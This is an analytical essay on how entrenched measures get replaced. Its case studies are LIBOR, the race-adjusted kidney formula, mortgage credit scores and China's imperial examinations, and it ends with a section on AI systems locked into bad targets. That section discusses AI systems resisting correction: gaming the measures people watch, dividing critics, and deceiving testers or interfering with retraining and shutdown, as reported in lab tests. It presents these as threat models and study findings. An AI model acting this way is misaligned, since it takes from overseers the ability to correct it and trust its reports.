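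The main American replacement for LIBOR was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing in 2018. It is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, so it doesn't rely on banks' estimates. Because these loans are very safe, SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR was. Replacing LIBOR with SOFR without an adjustment would therefore have moved money from lenders to borrowers.

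Fallback clauses, which apply if a rate disappears, added a fixed amount to the new rate to make up for the gap between it and the old one. In the standard clause for derivatives, three-month dollar LIBOR became SOFR compounded over the three months plus 0.26161 percentage points, the median gap between the two over five years. If compounded SOFR came to 5 percent, the contract paid about 5.26 percent. Firms that signed a common protocol, in force from January 2021, changed all their existing contracts with each other at once.

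Loans and bonds were harder to change. Bailey (2019), in *LIBOR*, reported good progress in derivatives and securities markets and named loans as the next step. Some older bonds could be changed only with the consent of every holder. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that switched American contracts to SOFR plus the same fixed amounts if they had no workable fallback, and protected the people who made the change against lawsuits.

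Most of the LIBOR rates in other currencies stopped at the end of 2021. Regulators gave the main dollar rates another 18 months, until 30 June 2023, almost six years after Bailey's first speech. For contracts that still hadn't changed, the administrator published a "synthetic" dollar LIBOR, a SOFR-based rate plus the fixed amount, until September 2024.

The fixed amount added to SOFR when it replaced LIBOR protected both sides of a contract on average, but not in every situation. Some American regional banks objected that SOFR could fall in a crisis just as their own borrowing costs rose. A few lenders tried new rates that included the risk of lending to banks, but none of these came close to replacing LIBOR.

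### The race adjustment in the kidney formula

Doctors can measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood by infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly it leaves in the urine. This is too much trouble for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a muscle waste product measured in an ordinary blood test. Two common American formulas also used the patient's age, sex and race. For patients recorded as Black, one formula raised the estimate by 21.2 percent and the other by 15.9 percent, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

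*The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes race, like age and sex, as a stand-in for muscle mass, and reports that adjusting for it made the original formulas more accurate. Critics replied that race is a social category that people record inconsistently. They also worried that the adjustment, by raising estimates of kidney function, made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed their treatment.

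The 15.9 percent adjustment could delay a Black patient's progress towards a kidney transplant. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time when estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 had a reported value of 20.9, and so could not yet start. The unadjusted estimate had to fall to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If it was falling by 2 a year, the patient's waiting time started about 16 months later than it would have without the adjustment.

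Drug doses and referrals to specialists also depended on the estimate. But doctors worked with the number on the laboratory report, and few needed to know how a computer had produced it.

Some hospitals dropped the race adjustment on their own from 2017. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the professional body for kidney specialists, set up a joint task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how the task force worked for over ten months and compared the options on accuracy, practicality and the consequences for patients. In September 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new formula that does not use race.

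The study behind the new formula, led by Lesley Inker, compared estimates with directly measured filtering rates. The table gives the median error in each group, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size:

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
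| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Direct measurement could therefore show how large each error was, but not which errors to accept. Compared with the old formula, the new one is less accurate for people who are not Black and about as inaccurate for Black people, but in the opposite direction. The task force had to judge that accepting these errors was better than treating patients differently by race. According to *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease*, a version that also uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood, comes closer to the measured rate and has a smaller gap between the groups. However, it requires an additional test.

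No single body ran the laboratories, but each could switch to the 2021 formula for estimating glomerular filtration rate by changing a calculation. The formula used the same creatinine result as the 2009 version and gave its answer in the same units. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) applied both formulas to stored test results for about 1.5 million adults in the US military's health system.

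Stored results also made it possible to correct some past decisions. The national transplant network had authority over the waiting list, and in 2022 it stopped transplant hospitals from using race-adjusted estimates. From January 2023, hospitals had a year to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment and to apply for the missing waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the list.

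The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so other patients moved down the list. It also came too late for people who had already died waiting. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that Black patients spend almost twice as long on waiting lists as white patients, but it describes many causes of unequal kidney care, of which the formula was only one.

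Outside the United States, the choice of formula is less settled. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes a rival European formula that omits race and was developed using data that included Black participants from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. The choice often makes little practical difference. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that, among 21,617 people in Amsterdam, the 2021 formula classified almost everyone as the 2009 formula had, though it modestly increased the number of people of African ancestry classified as having kidney disease.

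### Credit scores for American mortgages

A credit score is a proxy for the chance that a borrower will repay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most conventional American mortgages from lenders. For nearly 30 years, they accepted only one credit score, now known as Classic FICO, from the Fair Isaac Corporation. Their rules for the loans they buy effectively became the industry's, as The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* explains.

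Lenders built software to collect this score, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used it to set fees. Mortgage insurers referred to it in their requirements, and investors used it to judge the loans behind the securities they bought. A lender that preferred another score could not change these practices alone.

Classic FICO uses a borrower's debts at a single point in time and ignores rent. Two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 (built by the three large credit bureaus), track balances over time and can count rent payments. Researchers can test all three models without relying on any of them, by scoring past borrowers and checking who repaid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026) describes both newer models as more predictive than Classic FICO.

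The companies also had a regulator that could tell them to switch, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Even so, the change has taken longer than the end of LIBOR:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The FHFA and the two companies start work on new requirements |
| 2018 | Congress requires a process for validating other scores |
| October 2022 | The FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 |
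| Early 2024 | First target date for the switch passes |
| July 2025 | The FHFA lets lenders choose VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO, "effective immediately" |
| Late 2025 | Second target date passes |
| May 2026 | About 50 lenders begin a trial of VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders can use it |
| September 2028 | Target for general use of FICO 10T |

The first target slipped because the industry and members of Congress raised concerns, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. The July 2025 order had no immediate effect either. Four months later, Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) reported that lenders were still waiting for a table of fees for the new score and lacked past data for FICO 10T.

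An investor can make little use of a credit score of 700 without data on how earlier borrowers with that score behaved. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore figures for old loans in July 2024, but they did not agree terms with FICO for similar data until December 2025. By then, lenders had permission to use VantageScore, FICO's competitor. The competition may have hastened the agreement, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

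The FHFA also made the project easier by reducing what it asked for. Under the original plan, the two newer scores would together replace Classic FICO, and lenders would move from three credit bureaus' reports to two. This plan required a way to deliver several scores for one loan. In the version that went ahead, a lender sends one score through the existing system and still uses three reports. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept these requirements to limit the cost of the change.

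In the trial, lenders used VantageScore 4.0 for about 9 percent of the mortgages that the two companies turned into securities between May and August 2026, according to VantageScore figures in Inman's *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring* (2026). In September, 37 percent of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The 37 percent figure probably overstates VantageScore's use, because lenders can obtain both scores and then rely on Classic FICO.

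FICO 10T is further behind. According to Once, the first trial loans are due in December 2027 and a limited release in April 2028, though the FHFA warned that these dates could change. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, will accept both newer scores from 1 January 2027 but requires neither. When the FHA set that date in September, no FHA lender had publicly committed to using them, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*.

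A choice of credit scores creates a new problem because lenders can raise the average score without any borrower becoming more likely to repay. If two equally accurate models give a borrower 660 and 700, a lender that wants the lower fee will submit the 700. It will switch models when the other one gives a borrower the higher score. In April, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac planned separate fees for each score, which could have allowed for such differences, but they had unified the fees by late September, according to Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*.

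The FHA's rule only partly prevents lenders from choosing the credit score model that suits the borrower. The Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026) explains that if a lender submits scores from several models, the lowest result counts. A lender can avoid this rule by submitting a score from only the model that suits the borrower.

Some borrowers would lose from a complete switch to VantageScore. A mortgage executive quoted by Once described customers whose score rose from 642 to 708 under VantageScore, but a loan originator said that people with long credit histories, including herself, could score lower. Those who do can look for a lender that still uses Classic FICO, which makes the change less painful but also means that the old score has no end date.

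Lenders remain tied to FICO in other ways. Members of The Mortgage Collaborative, a network of lenders, were having trouble adapting to a new way of paying for the old score. On 1 December 2026 the network announced that it had asked FICO to postpone the new prices, due in January, because software and contracts would not be ready (The Mortgage Collaborative, 2026).

### China's imperial examinations

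China's civil service examinations were used to judge a man's fitness to govern, which is harder to observe than loan repayment. They began in 605 and became the main route into the elite under the Ming and Qing dynasties. Candidates wrote essays on Confucian texts at three levels, in their prefecture, the provincial capital and Beijing. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognize the candidate's handwriting.

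Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, describe how much families invested in the civil service examinations. In the middle of the Qing period, at least two million men sat each prefectural examination for about 30,000 places. A man with the average 1.5 percent chance at each attempt would have had about a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Those who passed paid no taxes, were exempt from corporal punishment and could earn money by teaching or assisting officials. Only a minority of households had enough land to support a candidate, but clans often paid for promising boys from poor families. Elman (2014), in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion*, puts the number of candidates at the local level at 4.5 million by 1850.

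A good essay did not show whether its author could run a province, and critics had complained for centuries that China's civil service examinations rewarded the wrong skills. In the seventeenth century, the scholar Gu Yanwu thought the rigid "eight-legged" essay did as much harm as burning books. The court dropped that essay form in 1663 but soon brought it back. Reformers abolished it again in 1898, and the Empress Dowager Cixi restored it within months. Most of the officials who could have changed the system had passed the examinations themselves.

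Wars provided evidence from outside the system. After defeats by Western powers and then by Japan in 1895, many intellectuals blamed an education that left out science and engineering. The government relaxed the essay format in 1901. When Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Chinese officials credited Japan's schools. Such evidence was much weaker than a measured filtering rate or a record of loan repayments, because Japan also had a different army, government and economy.

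Replacing the imperial examinations required schools and teachers that China mostly did not have. According to Chu's *The longer abolition of the Chinese imperial examination system (1900s–1910s)*, students were reluctant to attend the new schools because they charged tuition, whereas traditional academies paid scholars, and because they offered no clear career. In 1904 the government began to give graduates of the new schools the same titles that people earned in the examinations. Like a converter between two technical standards, this let students change systems without giving up what the old one offered.

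The number of registered modern schools rose from 769 in 1903 to 4,476 in 1904 and 8,277 in 1905, though many of the earliest were old academies under a new name. The government had approved a plan in January 1904 to phase out the examinations over ten years. But as the officials who called for immediate abolition argued, ambitious students had a reason to keep preparing for the examinations as long as they continued. These officials admitted that China had too few schools and teachers, but thought that delay would only postpone the supply of people with a modern education.

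A proposal to rebuild the examination hall in Beijing also affected the timing. It would have taken money from the new schools and, according to research that Chu cites, led Zhang Zhidong, a powerful provincial governor, to change his mind about abolishing the examinations gradually. The government now had to pay to keep the old system, as a factory does when its old machine wears out.

Cixi approved the abolition of the examinations on 2 September 1905. The number of modern schools reached 23,862 the following year, but the government kept awarding examination titles. It held special examinations for people who had lost their chance at the regular ones, and between 1906 and 1911 it gave about 10,500 titles to graduates of the new schools and foreign schools. Foreign missionaries also asked for titles for their pupils. Reformers tried to end the titles but had not succeeded when revolution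 brought down the dynasty.

### Who lost from abolition

The government offered men who had already passed the higher-level exams a few other routes to office. The gentry could also afford to send their sons to study in Japan, which the new system rewarded. Commoners who had spent years preparing for the exams got much less help.

Bai and Jia tested whether this loss drew people into revolution. Each of China's 262 prefectures had a quota for how many men could pass the entry-level examination. Because these quotas hardly changed for long periods, they were only loosely related to population, and men in some prefectures had lost a much better chance of passing than men in others. Bai and Jia compared the quotas with the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined revolutionary organizations between 1900 and 1906.

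After abolition, a prefecture with twice the quota per head was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one recorded revolutionary in a given year, compared with an average of 16 percent over the whole period. It was also about 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, compared with an average of 15 percent.

Prefectures' quotas had no connection with the anti-foreign Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, which suggests that high-quota prefectures were not already more rebellious. The effect of abolition is harder to isolate because the largest revolutionary organization was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the examinations ended, so its membership would have grown that year in any case. Bai and Jia checked when its members joined and found that quotas made a difference only after abolition.

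Bai and Jia also considered whether the revolutionaries were mainly members of the existing elite or people with a modern education. Students who had been to Japan joined in greater numbers, but this was equally true before 1905. The pattern best fitted resentment among people who had hoped to rise through the examinations, and Bai and Jia kept this interpretation in the journal version (2016).

The study is good evidence that abolition made some people more willing to join a revolution. It can't show that the dynasty would have survived had the examinations continued, because it compares prefectures, and all of them lost the examinations at once. It also doesn't follow that the government should have kept the examinations. It could have closed entry to new candidates and held examinations for a few more years for people who were already preparing, although that would also have delayed the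 growth of the schools.

### What each replacement lacked

A measure seems easier to replace when one body can end it, the replacement works with what users already have, people can see the measure's faults without relying on the measure itself, and those who would lose from the change get some protection.

| Measure | Who could end it | Fit with what users had | Independent evidence | Protection for losers |
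|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | The FCA could stop supporting it, but nobody could rewrite every contract | Poor until the fallback clauses added a fixed amount | Good: bank messages and records of actual borrowing | The fixed amount kept payments roughly level |
| Kidney formula | Each laboratory, and one network for the transplant list | Very good: same blood test, same units | Good: directly measured filtering rates | Lost waiting time restored, but nothing for those who moved down |
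| Mortgage credit scores | The FHFA | Good for the reports, poor for fees and past data | Good: loan repayments | Lenders can keep the old score |
| Imperial examinations | The court | Poor: new schools and teachers | Weak: military defeats | Some for men who had passed, little for those still preparing |

Whether a measure has a single owner is a poor guide to how quickly it can be replaced. The FHFA had clear authority over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, yet the change is unfinished after twelve years. Nobody had such authority over American laboratories, but the task force went from its first meeting to a national recommendation in little more than a year. The court in Beijing could act overnight, but training teachers took longer.

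Change was slow even when the evidence was good. Regulators had proof by 2012 that LIBOR had been manipulated, five years before anyone set a date for its end. The FHFA approved better credit-scoring models for mortgages four years before most lenders could use one. In both cases, people spent most of those years working on contracts, prices and data.

The kidney formula was also easier to replace because nobody earned money by raising a patient's estimate and no company sold the race adjustment. By contrast, traders profited from small movements in LIBOR, FICO sells its scores, and a family's income could depend on an examination. The formula was hardly a measured target in the full sense, so its quick replacement may be a poor guide to how easily people could replace a number that someone is paid to raise.

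Four cases are also too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since all four measures were at least partly displaced. GDP, which nobody can withdraw alone and which treaties refer to, has survived decades of criticism. A fair test would need more measures that survived, including some that had good replacements.

Replacing a measure changes only future decisions, so past decisions that affected people's lives must be corrected separately. Hospitals could do this because they had kept the creatinine results and could recalculate them with another formula. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could likewise calculate new scores for old loans. The Chinese government could not reassess past examination candidates in this way, because an essay on the classics contained little information about whether its author understood engineering.

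## Which mechanisms would attach to AI systems that optimize measured targets

Suppose a company supplies banks with an AI system that answers customers' complaints. It trained the system to raise the share of complaints closed within a day. After a year that share has risen, but the banks notice that many of the customers simply gave up. Correcting the target could mean changing any of five things:

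- the objective used in training, here a score for closing complaints quickly
- the deployed model, which is the trained system that now answers customers
- the product and its users, meaning the chat service and the people who rely on it
- the organizations and software built on the model's outputs, such as the banks' staffing plans, reports and bonuses
- the contracts and laws that name the measure, such as an agreement to pay the supplier for each complaint closed within a day

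Nobody has measured how strongly each of these resists change. The ratings in the table are inferences from the earlier cases and recent theoretical work.

| What might be locked in | What would hold it in place | Likely strength | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Data, tests and skills that fit the old score | Weak to moderate | One company can usually rewrite it |
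| Deployed model | The cost of retraining, and software that relies on the model's habits | Weak, unless the system itself resists | Suppliers replace models often |
| Product and its users | Stored history, familiarity and network effects | Moderate, but varies widely | The supplier can change the target without moving the users |
| Organizations and software | Complementary investments and lost skills | Strong | AI can do some of the work of moving |
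| Contracts and laws | The need for consent, and people who profit from the measure | Strong | A legislature or regulator can set a date |

### The objective and the model

Training adjusts a model over many rounds so that its outputs score better on the objective. The chips used for training are reusable capital, since the same chips can train a model either to close complaints or to solve them.

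Suppose the supplier's chips cost 1,000 and last five years. A new training run that occupied all of them for a month would use up a sixtieth of their life, or about 17. The supplier would also lose labelled examples worth 10 that are useful only for the old score, bringing its cost to 27. If 200 banks have each spent 1 on software and staff training that fit the closure rate, they stand to lose 200 in total, more than seven times as much. Owning the chips gives the supplier a strong reason to keep running AI systems of some kind but little reason to prefer one target.

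Hardware can still favour some kinds of AI over others. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which research directions succeed partly because they suit the machines available at the time. Deep learning, for example, suited graphics chips. Schieferdecker thinks that AI models, tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills similarly reinforce each other in software development. This would presumably favour objectives that existing tools can score easily. A benchmark that many companies use also has a network effect, because a company that reports results on a different test is harder to compare with its rivals.

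Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that some early choices, including those about training data and the rules a company trains its model to follow, may also affect successor models. He calls these choices "foundational imprints" but doesn't estimate how long their effects last.

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief with data to April 2026, finds that a language model usually remains among the best performers for their price for only a few months. This suggests that little holds a particular model in place, although a company that has published a model for others to download cannot recall the copies.

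However, replacing a model doesn't necessarily change the target, just as new wagons didn't change the rail gauge. The supplier's next model has to pass the company's existing tests and produce figures that the banks' software can read. The supplier could therefore replace its model twice a year and keep maximizing the closure rate.

### The product and the people who use it

Users of an AI product can build up a history with it that they cannot take elsewhere. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, discuss services that store past conversations which users could not reconstruct on their own. In one example, a customer disputes a loan decision, and the provider cites archived conversations for which the customer has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick expect the imbalance to matter most in long, high-stakes relationships, and less where users can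 see and delete what the provider has stored. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how many people stay with a service because they would lose their history by leaving.

The OECD lists other reasons for users to stay, including network effects, default settings and bundles with products they already have.

These ties keep users with a product but don't stop its supplier from changing the product's target. A supplier with a million loyal users can change the target for all of them in one update, much as the ARPANET's managers could set a date for their whole network to switch protocols. But the ties also reduce the pressure on the supplier to make the change, because users who dislike the current results are less likely to leave.

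### The organizations around the model

Deployers, the organizations that build an AI system into their own work, usually own the complementary investments that fit a measured target most closely. Schieferdecker distinguishes three ways an organization that develops software with AI can become dependent. Its finished systems may run only on one platform, its infrastructure may come from one provider, or its methods of producing software may suit one AI model. Those methods can include instructions to the AI, stored background knowledge, testing procedures and staff skills. She considers this third kind of dependence a new form of lock-in, because an organization could own all its finished programs and still be unable to produce the next one without its current supplier.

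A score can become part of many small decisions. A bank might pass a complaint to a human whenever the system's estimated chance of closing it falls below 70 percent, plan its staffing from the number of complaints passed on, and pay managers a bonus when that number falls. If the bank switches to a model that estimates the chance of solving the customer's problem instead, 70 percent no longer means the same thing. The bank has to choose a new cut-off and new staffing levels without past data to guide it. American mortgage lenders had this difficulty with VantageScore, even though they could already test how well it predicted repayment.

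Contracts also make a measure harder to change because the parties must consent. If 200 banks pay the supplier for each complaint it closes within a day, changing the measure takes 200 agreements, and the supplier may lose income from each one. A regulator that uses the closure rate to compare banks would have to change its rules too. The replacement of LIBOR shows that even a very large number of contracts can be changed, though it took almost six years.

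### Clarke's five mechanisms

Christiano feared that people would try to correct bad targets and fail, but he said little about what would stop them. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five mechanisms. Four of them closely match the economics and politics of lock-in:

| Clarke's mechanism | Counterpart in earlier cases | Where it mainly attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term competition | Each party loses by moving alone | Organizations |
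| Regulatory capture | People who gain from a rule use the gains to defend it | Contracts and laws |
| Ambiguity | Nobody can show that the alternative is better | Training objective |
| Dependency and lost skills | Complementary investments and switching costs | Organizations |
| Opposition by the AI systems | None | Deployed model |

Clarke thought that competition, capture and ambiguity would mostly delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make the failure permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, also considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in.

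Clarke's example of lock-in through competition is a police department that uses a crime-prediction algorithm biased against people of colour. A chief who stopped using it would have to hire more staff or risk a rise in reported crime, which could end the chief's career. Shah objected that if the choice is between a biased algorithm with lower crime and biased humans with higher crime, people might choose the algorithm even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this but added that choosing it now could entrench such algorithms before they become more powerful. Competition alone therefore isn't evidence of harmful lock-in, because a department may keep a system that is the better option.

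**Regulatory capture.** Clarke points to the $17 million Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. This resembles Pierson's account of laws that enrich the people who then defend them. Jedlička thinks the defenders of AI could include far more people than a few executives, because employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers would all depend on the industry's growth and could form a political bloc.

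But Jedlička mainly objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI leave out resistance. People who lose jobs or autonomy could form a bloc of their own, and he notes that American screenwriters have already campaigned for rules on AI. He cites historical parallels, such as the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but doesn't claim that history will repeat itself. A bloc that defends AI in general also has no obvious reason to defend a particular target. A chip maker earns the same whether the banks' system closes complaints or solves them, while a supplier with a bonus for quick closures earns more when complaints are closed quickly.

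**Ambiguity.** A system that raises a measured target also improves the evidence in its favour. Clarke credits Shahar Avin with the point that people find it easier to argue from clear measurements than from a vague sense that something is wrong. CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge officers, is an example without AI. Clarke cites a year in which New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, although officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. These figures come from a podcast, so they are rough. Even a 40 percent fall would be large enough to give CompStat's supporters a reasonable case for keeping it.

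Clarke worried that AI would make such distortions harder to catch, since people can question a police officer more easily than they can interpret a trained model. Shah replied that researchers can examine a model's workings more easily than those of a human brain. He expected AI systems of roughly human ability to work in separate roles and communicate in ordinary language, so institutions would stay about as easy to understand as they are now. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Their disagreement is partly about whether AI replaces individual workers or whole institutions.

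Clarke compares dependency on AI to dependency on electricity. If research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid rather than give up electricity. Dependency also grows as people lose skills. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, countries would probably close most of their medical and law schools.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an earlier stage of this process, in which a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also cuts off its future supply of experts, because people learn to judge difficult work by first doing routine work. Suppose a bank has 100 experienced complaint handlers, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and it hires no replacements. It has 59 after five years and 35 after ten. Going back to human handling becomes harder every year,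 even if the software never changes.

The bank depends on having some AI system, but not necessarily one with the present target. It could switch to a system that aims to solve complaints, provided somebody can still tell whether a complaint has been solved. Losing the people who can tell may do more to preserve a bad target than losing the people who could handle complaints by hand.

In the earlier cases, opposition to change came only from people, such as the owners of Britain's coal wagons, who wanted compensation if their wagons were replaced. Economic models of lock-in therefore do not account for a technology that acts to remain in use.

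Clarke describes two forms of opposition. In one, AI systems make everything look so good on the measures people watch that nobody sees a need for correction, which is an extreme form of ambiguity. In the other, a system resists a change because the change would lower its score on its current objective. A police system whose only goal is to minimize complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with longer plans might try to divide its critics or cut funding for research into alternatives. Clarke thought people's prospects were better if AI systems remained narrow, but the researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to build systems that can plan over long periods.

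In laboratory tests since 2024, some language models have deceived their testers or interfered with attempts to retrain or shut them down, mostly in situations that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour.

This mechanism would also change what a correction requires. A government can estimate how much money wagon owners will accept and compare that sum with the benefit of better wagons. If an AI system resists correction, there may be no equivalent payment, and each failed attempt could show the system what people plan to try next.

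Clarke's closest historical comparison is the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and tools, partly because tribes with guns devastated those without them. Trade at first made the Māori better off. Once established, the British broke land-use agreements, confiscated more land and fought wars to keep control. The case shows how a people can lose power through a series of individually sensible decisions. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the settlers had their own aims before trade began, while the dispute about AI systems is over whether they will acquire such aims.

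Clarke suggested looking for cases in which the mechanisms were present but did not produce lock-in. CFCs are one example. Industries depended on them and countries had short-term reasons to keep using them, but the Montreal Protocol still succeeded.

### Why a locked-in buyer checks less

Lock-in can also preserve a bad target by weakening the people who might discover it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. Their model has three steps:

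1. The vendor decides how easy to make its system to audit and how much effort to spend on preventing harm.
2. The deployer adopts the system if it meets a fixed standard for auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. If the system causes harm and somebody has usable evidence, the regulator penalizes the vendor and the deployer recovers part of its loss.

Switching costs reduce how much a deployer can recover from a vendor in a dispute, because a deployer that cannot credibly threaten to leave may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. If the switching cost is *s*, the deployer recovers 1 ÷ (1 + *s*) of what it could recover with no switching cost, which is half at *s* = 1 and a tenth at *s* = 9. A lower recovery makes evidence of harm worth less to the deployer, so it spends less on monitoring. The vendor then faces a smaller risk of a penalty and spends less on prevention.

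The vendor still meets the auditability standard, because it would otherwise lose the sale. It does no more than the standard requires, since extra openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance. For example, the complaints supplier might provide every document the banks' purchasing rules require while doing little for the customers who gave up.

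In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it:

| | Share the deployer recovers | Monitoring | Prevention | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 10% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching (portability) | 50% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to find.

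The last row overstates the value of portability. According to Burnat and Davidson's formula, an audit less than half as strong as the one in the example would eliminate the harm, however high the deployer's switching costs. Solving their equations gives an expected harm of about 0.21 with no switching costs and about 0.42 when switching is impossible. Lock-in therefore doubles the harm in this example, but removing it completely would still leave about a third of the original 0.60.

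The fall to zero also depends on the low cost of prevention. If prevention cost four times as much, the best outcome for society would still leave an expected harm of 0.35, because further prevention would cost more than the harm it avoided.

The model is theoretical, and Burnat and Davidson describe its numbers as illustrative. It has one vendor and one round of decisions, so vendors cannot compete or build reputations. It assumes that the audit is independent and that evidence always leads to a penalty, though Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become another form of proxy compliance when auditors and vendors both benefit from the appearance of rigour. They also show that compulsory incident reports or liability for actual harm could strengthen the vendor's incentive if they are enforced.

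Researchers could test whether deployers that have built a system more deeply into their work monitor it less, other things being equal. They could also test whether giving independent researchers access reduces the gap between the performance that vendors report and the performance others measure. The argument predicts both effects. Simply comparing industries wouldn't be enough, since organizations may integrate AI more deeply where it was safer to begin with.

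### Delegating and checking

People who use AI at work face a similar choice about how much to check. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Hila specifies only the order of the payoffs. Suppose two consultants compete for clients and receive the following:

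| | The other checks | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| You check AI's work | 3 | 1 |
| You delegate without checking | 4 | 2 |

Each consultant gains 1 by not checking, whatever the other does. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although they would get 3 if both checked. As with CFCs, agreeing on a date would not be enough, because each could still gain by breaking the agreement. They would need a way to detect and punish violations, as the southern railways' cartel had.

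Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in". Careful users come under pressure to stop checking because the majority produce more work in the same time. Hila also adapts Arthur's formula for the payoff from a technology with *n* users:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) ÷ *C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the benefit from each person who works the same way. In Arthur's version, the first part stays constant, but Hila lets quality fall once delegation becomes common, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

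The formula doesn't always produce lock-in. Suppose 100 people each choose between checking, which is worth 9.5, and delegating. Delegated work takes one unit of effort. Its quality is 10 until 20 people delegate, then falls with each additional person. Each person who delegates also adds 0.05 to the payoff of everyone who delegates.

| People who delegate | Payoff if quality falls by 0.02 per person | Payoff if quality falls by 0.08 per person |
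|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 60 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 8.6 |

If quality falls slowly, delegation keeps becoming more attractive, and the people who delegate have no reason to regret it. If quality falls quickly, people will probably stop switching to delegation when about 70 of them delegate, because by then checking is just as worthwhile. This matches Arthur's case in which payoffs fall with adoption and the market stays shared.

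Harmful lock-in needs a further condition, which could be that people don't notice the decline or that the loss falls on someone else, such as the consultants' clients. In the first case, all 100 people delegate and get 8.6 each when checking would have given them 9.5. Hila expects fluent, confident answers to hide errors, which makes this case plausible. But the argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, and Hila also describes outcomes in which a minority keeps checking or institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their claims come from.

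### What cheaper migration changes

AI could also weaken lock-in by doing the work of switching. Catalini and colleagues divide switching costs into work that a machine can do and coordination that depends on other people. Someone who changes banks has to transfer records, redirect regular payments and update settings. This work is tedious, but it is easy to check whether the data moved and the payments went through. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to make such work very cheap. A company whose customers stay mainly to avoid this work would then find it harder to keep them.

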